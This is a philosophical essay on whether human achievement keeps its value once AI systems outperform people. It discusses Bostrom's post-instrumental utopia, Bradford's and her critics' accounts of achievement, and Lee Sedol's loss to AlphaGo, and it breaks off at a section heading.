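# Whether human achievement keeps its point after advanced AI, and whether we should first know what we value

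## What is the worry about achievement after advanced AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do everything useful better than people can. Much of the writing on that prospect deals with lost wages or with machines escaping human control. A smaller body of philosophical work deals with achievement (or accomplishment), meaning the difficult things people bring about through their own competence. If achieving things is part of what makes a life good, people could lose something important even in a world where they were rich, healthy and safe. This raises the questions of whether the loss would be real and whether people should work out what they value before creating such a world, since they might not be able to go back.

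Tasmin Chu, an early-career mathematician, had expected to spend years on a problem in percolation. The field studies how connections form across a random network, as when water seeps through porous rock. On the night of 6 October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 mathematics papers generated by an AI model, and her problem was among those solved. According to Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026), she had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week, but her grief was for the years of quiet thinking. Matt Zaremsky, whose group had spent four years working towards a single conjecture and making about one breakthrough a year, compared the release to a company dynamiting a fossil dig and delivering the bones.

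Chu still has plenty to do. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, an essay by someone who has been a mathematician for 45 years, notes that OpenAI has already retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, and that research led by AI still requires people. But suppose that in ten years machines also choose the questions, build the theories, teach the students and catch one another's errors, all better than she could. She is still free to do mathematics, and she has a comfortable income whether she does it or not. When she proved a theorem in the past, other mathematicians learned something they would otherwise have had to wait for, but now anyone who wants the theorem can get it in an afternoon without her.

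The comfortable income matters to the example because the grief of October 2026 had several causes. Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs, spent the morning redrafting a research plan that had just become obsolete. Daily Maverick reports that many others were furious that OpenAI had published without warning or consultation. Secure salaries, warning and consultation would have prevented much of this grief. The worry about achievement concerns any grief that would have remained, and Chu's remark about the years of thinking suggests that some would have.

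### Shallow and deep redundancy

The AI transition is the change to a world where AI systems outperform people at nearly all useful tasks, and "the singularity" means a very fast version of it. Nick Bostrom became widely known for a book on how the transition might go wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes instead that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it produces. Human labour becomes obsolete, and the world becomes "post-instrumental", his term for a condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

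This assumption is generous, since it sets aside poverty, war and machines that turn against their makers, any of which may matter more than achievement. Granting it ensures that any loss that remains can't be blamed on bad government or an unfair division of the proceeds. Bostrom compares the exercise to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions so that physicists can see what matter consists of. He hopes to learn what human values consist of in the same way.

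Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* explains the distinction on which most of the book rests. Under shallow redundancy, nobody needs people for paid work. Bostrom thinks this is a relatively superficial problem. It calls for a culture of leisure and education in how to use it, and he can point to historical precedents. A redundant accountant could learn Italian, get fit and see more of her children.

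Under deep redundancy, nobody needs people's effort for anything, so the accountant's new occupations become unnecessary, as her old one did. People run partly to keep their heart and muscles healthy, and few would run in bad weather otherwise. Bostrom imagines nanobots, machines small enough to work inside the body, that condition it overnight. The Italian lessons become pointless too if an AI system can edit the language directly into her brain. Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, another review of the book, applies the same reasoning to shopping and parenting. It suggests that a child might be better off with an AI nanny that has the right flaws. In each case the accountant can still do the activity, but she has lost a reason to do it, often the one that motivated her.

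The worry is more serious for work meant to help other people, because carrying on with it may be wrong. Chu could keep proving theorems without harming anyone, but a doctor who insisted on treating patients herself when a machine would treat them better would make sick people worse off for the sake of her own achievement. The same goes for the parent, if the nanny really is better for the child.

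### Čapek and Keynes

The worry is about a century old. The Czech writer Karel Čapek put it into his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot". In the English version (1923), Harry Domin manages a factory that makes artificial workers. He promises that within ten years they will produce so much corn and cloth that goods will be practically free, poverty will end, and people will have nothing to do but perfect themselves. Alquist, the firm's builder, answers that there was something good in service and "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness". Domin concedes that Alquist may be right, but says that people who set out to transform the world cannot reckon with what is lost.

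Births then cease, and the robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he is a worker. Alquist makes his objection in the first act, before the revolt that most people remember. Everyone on stage still expects Domin's plan to succeed, and he objects to what it would bring if it did.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years. Barring important wars and a large rise in population, he thought, they would have solved the economic problem or have a solution within sight. Evolution had shaped human impulses for the struggle to subsist, so mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". He expected something like a general nervous breakdown, and thought he could already see it among the wives of the well-to-do, who no longer had to cook and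 clean and had found nothing more amusing to do. In the meantime, he proposed sharing the remaining work through three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes worried about shallow redundancy, the loss of the need to work. He thought people struggled with leisure because they had been trained too long to strive rather than to enjoy, and that they would learn with experience. He did not doubt that leisure well spent would be worth having. In the world Bostrom describes, there is no work left to share out, and it is unclear whether pastimes would still be worthwhile either.

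### The argument in three premises

The argument behind the worry depends on a distinction between two kinds of value. A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having because of what it leads to, and intrinsic value if it is worth having apart from anything it leads to. Keynes caricatured a man who has lost sight of intrinsic value. The man does not love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on to the end of cats. Most activities have some of each kind of value. Chu's proof would have been useful to other mathematicians, and working it out might also have been good in itself. A post-instrumental world takes away the usefulness, and the dispute is over how much of the other value would remain.

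In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. After the transition, nobody will need human effort for anything.
2. Effort that nobody needs achieves nothing of worth.
3. Nothing else in people's lives will make up for the loss of worthwhile achievement.

So even a transition that goes well materially will leave people with a loss that nothing makes good.

Calling the end of human achievement a loss also assumes that achievements now have value beyond their results. Someone who thinks a proof is valuable only because it establishes a theorem can agree that human achievement will end and see nothing to regret.

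In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander fears that the inhabitants of such a utopia would mistakenly feel that their lives were meaningful. They could give themselves bliss and a powerful sense of meaning whenever they liked. The argument deliberately leaves out boredom, because a technology that can teach someone Italian by editing their brain could presumably remove boredom the same way. On this view, a survey reporting that everyone in the post-instrumental world is delighted would not settle whether their lives are meaningful.

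Each premise has its critics. Critics of the claim that nobody will need human effort can point to what machines still cannot do. The mathematician in Nautilus describes the invention of compressed sensing, a technique that lets a hospital scanner build an image from far fewer measurements, and doubts that current AI models would have known to ask the questions behind it. That may well be true, but it is evidence only about current models. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal (roughly, the Nobel Prize of mathematics) in July 2026, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at the work mathematicians do now. He said so in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians. Many of the others interviewed expected AI to keep complementing human talent, so the profession has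 no agreed forecast.

A stronger objection does not depend on forecasts. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that an answer is not yet a solution, even when a computer has certified it. To solve a mathematical problem properly, someone must supply a proof that human mathematicians can understand and use. If human understanding is part of the aim, people would remain necessary however much machines improved. But this does not quite show that their effort would remain necessary. If machines can install understanding in a brain without study, people could skip the years of thinking that Chu was grieving for.

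Other critics accept that nobody will need the effort but deny that this makes it worthless. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, says AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports that he compares mathematics to chess, which people still study and enjoy long after computers overtook them. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example from Bostrom's discussion of games and sports. Anyone with the money can hire a helicopter to the summit of Everest, and nobody thinks this spoils the climb for those who walk up.

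These examples count against the second premise as stated, which says that *no* unneeded effort achieves anything of worth. It is less clear how far they apply beyond games. Chess results were never needed the way a cure is, so chess players had little usefulness to lose. De Toffoli and Duede grant that the advice to mathematicians to keep playing is partly right, and that a well-played game of Go can be an achievement even in defeat. But they call the advice an unnecessary retreat because it treats mathematics as a game. To settle the question, we need an account of what an achievement is and where its value comes from.

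The remaining reply is to admit the loss and say that something else makes up for it. Hammerton reports that Bostrom sometimes leans this way, suggesting that lives in his utopia might be short of one kind of meaning but full of pleasure, beauty and love of what is good. Hammerton objects that this reply needs an account of how to weigh the different goods in a life, which Bostrom's book does not provide. The third premise is also ambiguous. It might mean that people will be worse off on balance, which is hard to believe of someone who gives up her career and gains perfect health and an extra century of life. Or it might mean only that nothing else can substitute for achievement, so that she is better off overall but has still lost something. The second reading is much easier to defend, but it gives much less reason to resist the transition.

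How much people stand to lose depends on how much they achieve now. Astral Codex Ten observes that most people are not revolutionising society but just getting by, and that they could keep doing so more happily in utopia. This is partly right, but it measures achievement by its public effect. Someone who brings up three children on a small wage has competently done something difficult that other people needed. If achievements like that count, the worry applies to far more people than Fields medallists.

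### Whether to find out first

If the argument fails, concern for achievement is no reason to delay the transition. If it succeeds, but people could reverse the transition whenever they liked, they could try the new world, notice what they missed and take some of the work back after a few disappointing years. The worst case is a real loss that nobody can reverse, because people would then learn what achievement had been worth to them only after giving it up. The strength of the reason to find out beforehand therefore depends on how likely the loss is, how large it would be and how hard it would be to reverse. Even a modest chance of a large and permanent loss would justify some inquiry. Whether it would justify any delay is a harder question, since people may die of diseases that a faster transition would have cured.

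Mathematics already offers a small example of an irreversible loss. After the October release, the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that nobody can unhear a spoiler, Daily Maverick reports. Once a proof is public, no later policy can give anyone else the chance to find it first. Skills could also be lost if a generation saw no reason to train its successors, though later people might recover them with effort.

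Keynes expected the change to come gradually, so he thought "mild preparations" would be enough, such as experiments in the arts of life. Bostrom expects a critical juncture at which civilisation makes consequential choices about its future, which he gives as a reason to take up the questions now. Hammerton complains, fairly, that Bostrom's book never returns to this point, so readers don't learn which choices the philosophy is supposed to inform. One candidate is whether to alter human nature, which Bostrom assumes will become entirely malleable. People who felt the lack of achievement could edit the feeling away. Once everyone had done so, nobody would be left who wanted to reverse the change or could say from experience what had been lost.

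## What is an achievement, and is it good in itself?

If a proof is worth something only because other mathematicians can use it, Chu's work loses its worth once nobody needs it from her, but some of that worth might survive if it lies in what she did to find the proof. Philosophers were late to ask whether achievement is good in itself. In 1968 Roderick Chisholm summed up Western thinking about what is good in itself in a list that included pleasure, love, knowledge, beauty and the exercise of virtue. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, points out that the list left out achievement, although many people make large sacrifices for it. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), the book he reviews, is the most thorough attempt to fill this gap, and much later work builds on it or disputes it.

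In *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post summarising her book, Bradford asks separately what makes something an achievement and why achievements are valuable. Something can therefore meet her definition and still be worthless or even bad.

### Process, difficulty and competence

Bradford holds that every achievement has a process that leads to a product. The product may be separate from the process, like a novel, or it may be the activity itself, like a musical performance. But an acorn growing into an oak tree is also a process with a product, and it isn't an achievement, so she needs further conditions.

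The process must be difficult. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with only one arm, but not for most people. Bradford thinks difficulty consists entirely in effort. Talking in one's native language is very complex, but it isn't difficult because it takes no effort. Holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes is difficult, though hardly complex. On her account, only effort above a certain intensity counts, and there has to be enough of it for the kind of activity in question, so a marathon requires more than a board game. If all effort counted, a slight effort could outweigh any other by going on long enough. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, illustrates this problem with mindless television, which would become harder than any feat for someone who watched enough of it.

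The last condition is competent causation, which means, roughly, that a person must bring the result about by knowing what she is doing. Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, uses the case of an archer who attempts a hard shot from a long way off and shoots badly, but the wind carries the arrow onto the bull's-eye. She reaches a difficult goal without achieving anything because she did not competently cause the result. Luck may still contribute to an achievement, and Bradford counts both the development of penicillin and a win over a large field of very skilled runners as achievements.

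She measures competence by what a person knows about how her actions produce the result. She uses justified true beliefs as a stand-in for knowledge, and a belief weighs more if it covers more of the chain of causes:

competence = weighted sum of the justified true beliefs the person has about the activity ÷ weighted sum of all those she could have about it

The division explains why someone can tie shoes competently while knowing much less than a competent builder of nanomachines. But it gives odd results in other cases. In *Succeeding Competently*, von Kriegstein (2019) discusses Rudy, who drives well but believes that his car runs on AA batteries. A course on engines would raise Rudy's score without making him drive any better. His friend Ben knows everything about cars and driving, so his score is nearly perfect, but he has never been in a car and would probably crash it. Von Kriegstein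 proposes instead that a person's actions must make success likely, and that she must act as she does for that reason. This test needs some account of long shots, since many great achievements were unlikely to succeed. Still, it seems closer to what people mean by competence, and it doesn't count the archer's bad shot as competent.

### Why the product is not the whole value

On what Bradford calls the Simple Product View, an achievement is worth exactly as much as the thing it produces. The view seems natural for a cancer cure, but it would also make it very hard to reject the second premise of the worry, that effort nobody needs achieves nothing of worth. On this view, if anyone can get a theorem proved in an afternoon, Chu adds nothing to its value by proving it herself.

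One objection to the Simple Product View is that it makes climbing Everest a waste of effort if a helicopter can reach the summit. Being on top of a mountain has little value in itself, and a passenger gets just as much of it as a climber. A defender could answer that the real product is the climb. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, reports Bradford's reply that the defender must then explain what is good about climbing, and that any appeal to tenacity, strength or courage relies on difficulty again. This reply is a little hasty, because someone might value the climb for the exhilaration or the company, neither of which is a kind of difficulty.

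Bradford's other argument compares two novelists who write equally good novels. Smith has the usual mix of good days and writer's block. Jones has that too, but his house also burns down with several months of work in it, his dog dies, his wife leaves him and he suffers from severe depression. Bradford thinks Jones's novel is clearly the greater achievement. Since the novels are equally good, the difference must come from the process, and Jones's process differs from Smith's in being more difficult.

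Many people will share Bradford's judgement about Jones, but it concerns how much he achieved. Few would choose his year over Smith's, and she can accept this because she thinks achievement is only one good among many. It also matters that hardly any of Jones's extra trouble had to do with writing.

Suppose one person learns everything there is to know about medieval shipping by spending four years on a dissertation, and another learns it by swallowing a pill. They know the same things, but only the first has done something she can be proud of. The accountant's instant Italian is a similar case. The comparison is imperfect because the student has probably also learned to read old handwriting and distrust her sources, though a better pill could supply those skills too. But no pill could make it true that the person who swallowed it had done the work. At most, it could give them a false memory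 of doing it. Whether having done the work is worth four years of someone's life is a separate question.

### Will and reason together

If difficulty adds value, we need to know why, since people normally try to avoid it. *The Value of Achievements* (Bradford, 2012) suggested an answer, which the book develops. Bradford begins from perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in exercising characteristic human capacities well. Almost every perfectionist since Aristotle has counted reason as one of these capacities. Bradford adds the will, by which she means the capacity to carry out a choice through perseverance. She argues that nearly everyone exercises it and that it seems worth developing.

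The definition and the explanation then fit together. Doing something difficult exercises the will, and causing something competently exercises reason. In an achievement a person exercises both in a single process with a single aim, and Bradford thinks that this unity has a value of its own:

essential value of an achievement = value of exercising the will + value of exercising reason + value of their unity

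So nobody could get the same value by holding a rock overhead all morning and planning a holiday in the afternoon, even if the amounts of will and reason were equal. She calls this value essential because every achievement has it. A good product can add to an achievement's value, but not every achievement has one.

The sum doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the product. If Bradford is right, the second premise is false, and Chu could have the full essential value of a hard proof even in a world full of AIs that are better mathematicians.

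The problem with this account is that it makes the value of achievement just as easily available to everyone else. Hirji notes that a third-grader who solves a simple equation may achieve as much as a brilliant mathematician who discovers a proof, so long as they put in equal effort. Von Kriegstein makes the same point by comparing a third-grader who swims a mile with Michael Phelps, who won Olympic gold. This equality has some appeal, and it fits the parent from the last section who brings up three children on a small wage. But Chu would be surprised to hear that a primary school pupil could achieve something with the same essential value as her research.

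The account also has trouble explaining why success matters. Von Kriegstein points out in *Perfection and Success* that the best plan, carried out with the greatest effort, can still fail through bad luck. Someone who fails this way has exercised her will and reason as fully as if she had succeeded. Yet most people would say that the Wright brothers did something much better by getting their machine to fly than they would have done by failing through no fault of their own. A perfectionist can reply that such a failure has everything that matters, and von Kriegstein thinks she should give this reply, though he finds it very counterintuitive. Zaremsky's group had already exercised plenty of will and reason in four years of work when OpenAI released its papers. On the perfectionist's strict view, the mathematicians already had most of the value, which makes their reaction hard to understand.

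Bradford defends the claim that exercising the will is good by pointing to hobbies. People bake their own bread and brew their own beer when they could easily buy better, and leisure is the time when they do things for their own sake. She also imagines a utopia where everything people need is within arm's reach and a pill cures boredom. As Dunkle reports the argument, she expects that people there would still set themselves challenges. Since they wouldn't need the challenges for anything, even to relieve boredom, she concludes that there must be something worth choosing in the difficulty itself.

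This argument rests on a prediction that could be wrong. People raised in such a place might just take the pill and do nothing. Even if they did look for challenges, they might do it out of habit or to impress their neighbours. The hobbies are better evidence because they are real, but most home bakers also enjoy baking, and some like being praised for their bread.

### When difficulty adds nothing

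Bradford needs to account for difficulty that people bring on themselves. A researcher trying to cure cancer might refuse all funding and ignore every previous study, and so succeed several years later than she could have. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), a blog post on Bradford's work, explains that Bradford can still say the extra difficulty made hers a greater achievement, but patients died while they waited, and their deaths matter far more than anything the researcher gained. The same reasoning applies to washing clothes on a washboard when people have better things to do.

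A fair test therefore needs a difficulty without harmful side effects. Dunkle imagines a writer who injects capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies burn, under his skin before he writes an essay. The essay is just as good, he writes it just as competently, and no one else suffers. Bradford's account implies that he has still achieved more than he would have without the injection, which is hard to believe. Hassan points out that weightlifters who want a greater challenge add weight to the bar rather than remove their fingers. Even if a weightlifter numbed a few fingers for a while and came to no harm, he argues, it isn't obvious that this would add as much to the achievement as an equal amount of extra difficulty in the lift itself. Hassan concludes that a difficulty counts for more when it is part of the task. Most of what happened to Jones was not part of his task, although it made the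 task harder.

The blog post adds an example from mathematics. As a student, its author solved problems by long, brute-force methods, while a friend found short, elegant solutions. The friend's work looked like the greater mathematical achievement, although it seems to have taken him less effort. Elegant methods may be harder to find in some other sense, but then difficulty can't just be the effort a person actually makes.

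Hirji supports the point with a case adapted from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*. William and Judith are siblings in Elizabethan England with equal talent for poetry. William goes to school and then to London, and writes some of the classics of Western literature. Judith, who has household chores and a marriage she did not want, educates herself from her brother's books and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If we count the effort of overcoming all this, Bradford's account gives Judith's achievement more essential value than William's, and more than the achievement she would have had with his advantages. Hirji thinks Judith did something impressive by writing at all, but that her circumstances deprived her of the achievement she was capable of as a poet.

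Other cases involve too little effort. A virtuoso violinist plays a Paganini caprice with ease. Bradford accepts that the performance is therefore no achievement for him, though it would be for almost anyone else, and suggests that his real achievement may have been becoming a virtuoso. Hirji imagines that he hurts his wrist just before the concert and cannot play. He has still done all the years of training, but he has achieved less than if he had performed. She adds that he can be proud of the ease, because it shows how far he has developed his skill.

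The inspired poet is a harder case for Bradford than the violinist. She reads for pleasure and now and then writes an astonishing short poem without any struggle. She may be exercising reason, if reason includes a feeling for which word is right, but she hardly exercises her will, and she has no years of gruelling practice for Bradford to credit instead. Most writers would find such poems very hard to produce, but that doesn't help Bradford, because on her account the value comes from actually exercising the will. Either the poems are not valuable achievements for the poet, or achievement doesn't need effort, and the second is much easier to accept.

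Hirji keeps the process, product and competence conditions, but replaces the difficulty condition with the requirement that an achievement test the limit of one of a person's characteristic capacities. She suggests theoretical and practical reason, creativity, physical ability and probably the will. A person can then achieve a great deal with one capacity and little with another. Jones matches Smith as a writer and surpasses him in force of will, while Judith shows great will but never gets to use her creativity to the full. Hirji admits that "testing the limit" is vague, and she leaves the list of capacities for further work. But Bradford's threshold of sufficient effort is vague too, and Hirji's account fits the cases better.

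The two accounts also have different implications for a world without necessary work. Bradford values effort, so on her view Judith's chores and unwanted marriage add to the essential value of her sonnets, while on Hirji's view they only hinder her from developing her talent. A society rich enough to give every Judith an education, an income and a room would therefore remove one source of achievement on Bradford's view and create a great deal of achievement on Hirji's. The product also matters more to Hirji, because a poet who never writes anything good has not fully used her gift. But Hirji's account requires only that the poem be good, not that anyone need it.

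### Dunkle's competition account

Dunkle tries to defend the idea that difficulty is what makes achievements valuable by measuring difficulty in other people's effort, regardless of how hard the achiever worked. The measure compares the average effort that everyone who does or has done the same kind of thing would need to match the achiever's result with the average effort behind a typical result of that kind. The achievement has value if the first figure is sufficiently larger than the second, and its value grows with the gap.

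Dunkle describes a novelist, Sofía, who moves to rural New England for a harsh winter. She writes easily every day and finishes the first draft of her most acclaimed book in two months. To use invented numbers, suppose an average novel takes an average novelist 100 units of effort, and one as good as Sofía's would take 300. Sofía gets credit for the extra 200 even if she used only 50. The virtuoso and the inspired poet get credit in the same way. The writer who injects capsaicin under his skin gets no extra credit unless most of his colleagues do the same.

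An obvious objection is that personal struggle sometimes seems to matter. The jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt lost the use of two fingers on his fretting hand and became one of the most accomplished players of all time. Dunkle replies that Reinhardt achieved two things. Relearning the guitar with two fingers was an unusual task that we should compare with similar tasks, so the injury made that achievement greater. But we should compare his music with other music, because rating it more highly for the injury would be condescending. This reply seems right and is the best part of the paper.

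Dunkle is less convincing about luck. He drops the competence condition, so a treasure hunter who wanders through a desert with a dowsing rod and trips over a well-hidden hoard has a valuable achievement. By the same reasoning, the archer whose bad shot the wind corrected should have one too. Dunkle supports this with two cases. In the first, an average baseball player misjudges where a curveball is heading and swings lower than he means to, but the two mistakes cancel out and he hits a match-winning home run. In the second, a diver competently searches a vast stretch of the Pacific and finds a wreck against the odds. Both look like achievements, but the diver was competent and the batter was relying on instincts he had built up over years. These cases show that competent people can also be lucky, which Bradford already allowed, but they don't show that the dowser has achieved anything.

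The account also makes the value of what a person does depend on how good her competitors are, and therefore on who counts as a competitor. Dunkle means actual people, living or dead, who can include the person's own earlier self. If Usain Bolt broke his 100-metre record so often that every other sprinter gave up, we would judge his latest run by the effort it would have taken him before. If a machine could count as a competitor and needed almost no effort to produce the same proof as Chu, her work might lose value even though what she did hadn't changed. Bradford's and Hirji's accounts do not have this consequence, because they concern only what a person does with her own capacities.

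### Achievements that do harm

Bradford accepts that a brilliantly planned art theft is an achievement, because it is difficult and competent and ends in a product. She accepts that far greater crimes can meet her definition too, even if people don't normally call them achievements. Whether there is anything good about such achievements is an awkward question, because if exercising will and reason together is always valuable, then it is valuable when thieves do it.

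Von Kriegstein considers her possible replies. She could say that an achievement has value only if its product isn't bad, but that would make an ingenious practical joke worthless, a conclusion she finds "schoolmarmish". If she instead weighs the good process against the bad product, a sufficiently difficult atrocity could be good overall. Counting the vice of pursuing an evil aim as a further evil makes this outcome rarer but still possible. She finally places the additional badness in the combination of process and product, and admits that the total could still be positive. Von Kriegstein asks why she worked so hard to avoid such conclusions if she was going to accept one.

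He has a point. A condition that came in degrees might work better, since the joke could keep most of its value while the atrocity kept none. Bradford would then have to give up the claim that the value of the process is wholly independent of the product. But this would not help the case for the second premise, because effort that harms people is very different from effort that nobody needs. The doctor who won't hand her patients over to a better machine harms them, so her achievement may have no value, but that reasoning doesn't apply to Chu's theorems, which hurt no one.

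### The case against value in itself

Someone could argue that no feature of achievement makes it good in itself. On this view, achievements are good only for the pleasure, status, skill and useful results they bring.

A hard success usually feels better than an easy one, impresses more people and teaches more, so people may well have come to value difficulty itself by association. Washing clothes on a washboard is hard but brings few of these benefits, and few people miss it. A community that admires persistence also gets more useful work out of its members, so it has reason to teach its children to admire people who struggle, even if the struggle does those people no good. The best examples of difficulty being valuable in itself also tend to include some of these benefits. A climber on Everest, for instance, gets a thrill, strong legs and a story to tell.

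One way to test the view is to imagine an achievement without its benefits. Dunkle claims that creating a beautiful and original artwork makes an artist's life better even if the work burns in a studio fire immediately afterwards. The fire destroys the useful results, but the artist keeps her skill and the satisfaction of having finished. So suppose that she also dies in the fire, just after finishing the painting and before she has enjoyed it or shown it to anyone. Some people will feel strongly that finishing it still made her life better, others will think it did not, and it is difficult to know how to argue with either.

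A better test holds the benefits equal. Suppose the archer never notices the wind. She hits the bull's-eye, believes she made a superb shot, and enjoys the applause. She is as pleased and as popular as if the shot had been good. She can be just as skilful, too, because good archers sometimes shoot badly. If a real hit would still have been even slightly better for her, achievement has some value besides the four benefits. This seems plausible, but the difference may be small because a single shot at a target is a minor achievement.

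### How theories of well-being classify achievement

The disagreement is part of a larger one about well-being, which Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines as what is good for someone in itself. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into hedonism, desire-satisfaction views and objective-list theories. Perfectionism is either an objective-list theory or an explanation of what belongs on the list.

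Hedonists hold that only pleasure and freedom from pain make a life go well. For them achievement is only a means to these, so a post-instrumental world that could supply the same pleasure directly would fully replace it. On a desire-satisfaction view, a person is better off when she gets what she wants. If Chu wants to prove a theorem, proving it is good for her, and merely feeling that she had proved it wouldn't satisfy her desire. But on this view achievement is good only for people who want it. If Chu edited the desire out of her brain, then on the simplest version of the view she would lose nothing by never proving anything again.

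An objective list contains things that are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. *The Elements of Well-Being* suggests that, besides pleasure, the list might include, for example, knowledge, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, includes accomplishment with happiness, knowledge and personal relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Martin Seligman proposes a similar list for psychology that also includes accomplishment. These lists match what many people say they want for their children, but they don't explain why each item belongs on them.

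Perfectionism could supply the missing explanation, since knowledge, friendship and achievement might all be good as exercises of human capacities. Von Kriegstein doubts that this does much to support the theory. He says perfectionists tend to adjust their account of human nature until it yields the right list of goods, in which case the fit is not evidence for the theory. Bradford is open to this objection because one of her tests for which capacities count is whether they seem worth developing.

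These theories disagree most sharply about people who have edited away their wish to achieve. A hedonist would ask only whether these people felt good, and a simple desire theorist only whether they had what they now wanted. An objective list theorist who counts achievement as a good would say they had given up something valuable and the ability to miss it. Perfectionists should agree if the editing led people to stop using their capacities.

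Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument against hedonism. In it, scientists offer to stimulate a person's brain to give her whatever experiences she likes. She would float in a tank with electrodes on her head, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people had good reason to refuse, because they want to do certain things and the machine gives them only the experience of doing them.

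If it is reasonable to refuse the machine, pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well, and writing a novel is worth more to someone than only seeming to write one. This supports the archer case. But people might refuse for reasons unrelated to achievement, such as wanting their friends to be real or being attached to the life they already have. Psychologists have since tried to test this last explanation by experiment. A desire theorist can also accept the refusal as easily as Bradford can, because a person who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants in the machine. The thought experiment therefore counts against hedonism but does not show which rival theory is right.

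Nozick's thought experiment doesn't show that achievement needs to be useful, either. The person in the tank hasn't written the novel they think they have, but someone who climbs Everest while helicopters fly overhead has still climbed it. Even inside the machine, a mathematician who worked out a proof herself would have a real proof. People in a post-instrumental world could stay out of the tank and still find that nobody needed anything they did.

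Being needed may be a source of value in its own right, and it is easy to confuse with producing something useful. If a doctor cures a patient whom any of her colleagues would have cured an hour later, the cure is just as valuable, but the patient did not need her in particular. None of the accounts above treats being needed as a separate good. The table lists it alongside the other candidates.

| Source of value | Why it might matter | Main problem | If nobody needs the result |
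|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A cure is worth more than a failed attempt at one | A helicopter passenger reaches the same summit as a climber | A good poem or proof is still good, but people could get one without the effort |
| Difficulty | Jones seems to achieve more than Smith, and Bradford credits his exercise of will | Pointless pain adds nothing, and the inspired poet makes no effort | It survives if people choose hard things, though on Dunkle's account it depends on the comparison class |
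| Skill | Hirji values the full use of talent, even when it comes easily | Testing one's limits is vague, and a faultless failure may show as much skill as a success | It survives if people still develop their abilities |
| Pleasure | Succeeding feels good, and a hedonist needs no other explanation | The archer enjoys her lucky shot as much as a good one | It survives, and technology could also supply it directly |
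| Recognition | People want others to admire what they do | Admirers can be wrong, and they may admire the wrong things | It survives as long as people still admire one another's efforts |
| Being needed | A person's effort makes a difference that nothing else would have made | Nobody needed the first ascent of Everest | It disappears |

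## Does an achievement lose value when a machine does it better or first?

A machine can get in the way of an achievement by doing the thing better, by doing it first, or by offering so much help that the person no longer has to do it, and each of these takes away something different. Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, faced a program that played better than he did. A model solved Chu's percolation problem before she could. Many other researchers still have problems to solve, but they can now hand over as much of the work as they like.

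### A machine that plays better

Lee Sedol had won 18 world Go titles when he played DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He lost the five-game match 4–1. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) report in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that he retired on 27 November 2019 in despair, because he saw no point in continuing when he could not compete with the machines. He said that even if he became the number one player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

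In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan asks what Sedol could have been right to be upset about. He is less interested in Sedol's actual motives for leaving Korean Go, which may have been partly political. Karlan accepts that being the greatest player of all time is a special achievement that no human can have any more, but he thinks the loss is small. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, one would still be the greatest, and that would be worth almost nothing. And if two superb players met repeatedly and the same one always won narrowly, nearly all the value would be in the games they played.

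That seems right about rank, but a champion also produces games, and Karlan mentions that people study the records of top games for their strategy and beauty. Once a stronger program exists, a student who wants to know the best move will consult the program, so Sedol's games become less useful as lessons. This is a loss in the product, and it may be bigger than the loss of first place.

Karlan also thinks Sedol compared himself with the wrong thing. A fighter jet could beat Usain Bolt over 400 metres, and nobody thinks less of sprinters for it. On Karlan's view, AlphaGo's win was not an achievement. AlphaGo could play millions of games in the time a person needs to play tens or hundreds, so learning Go was not difficult for it in any obvious sense, and it probably lacked the beliefs that competent action requires.

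The jet comparison is weaker than it looks, because a jet doesn't run, whereas AlphaGo made legal moves on the same board as Sedol. The point about beliefs could also go out of date, since Karlan allows that a later system might really be an agent. His best example avoids both problems. If we discovered aliens who could exercise a rational will just as people do, people would have as much reason as before to develop their own. Perfectionists care about capacities that are characteristic of human beings, and those capacities don't have to be unique to them. So a well-played human game should keep its value even if thinking matters more than running and machines can now think.

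The answer is less simple if we judge difficulty, as Dunkle does, by how much effort competitors would need. To use invented numbers again, suppose the average professional would need 300 units of effort to match one of Sedol's best games and puts 100 into an ordinary one, a gap of 200. If we add nine copies of AlphaGo for every professional, each needing no effort, the averages fall to 30 and 10, and the gap falls to 20. Sedol's game would lose nine-tenths of its value because someone had started more copies of a program, which is absurd. If we count AlphaGo only once, the game keeps nearly all its value, since one extra competitor among a thousand professionals would hardly change the averages. Machines don't belong in the comparison class, and anyone who measures achievement this way should say so.

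When a machine plays better than the best human players, they therefore lose the top rank and some of the admiration that came with it, and their games become less useful. Playing well is still as difficult and takes as much skill as before, and it is still as enjoyable unless the player mostly enjoyed being the best.

### A machine that gets there first

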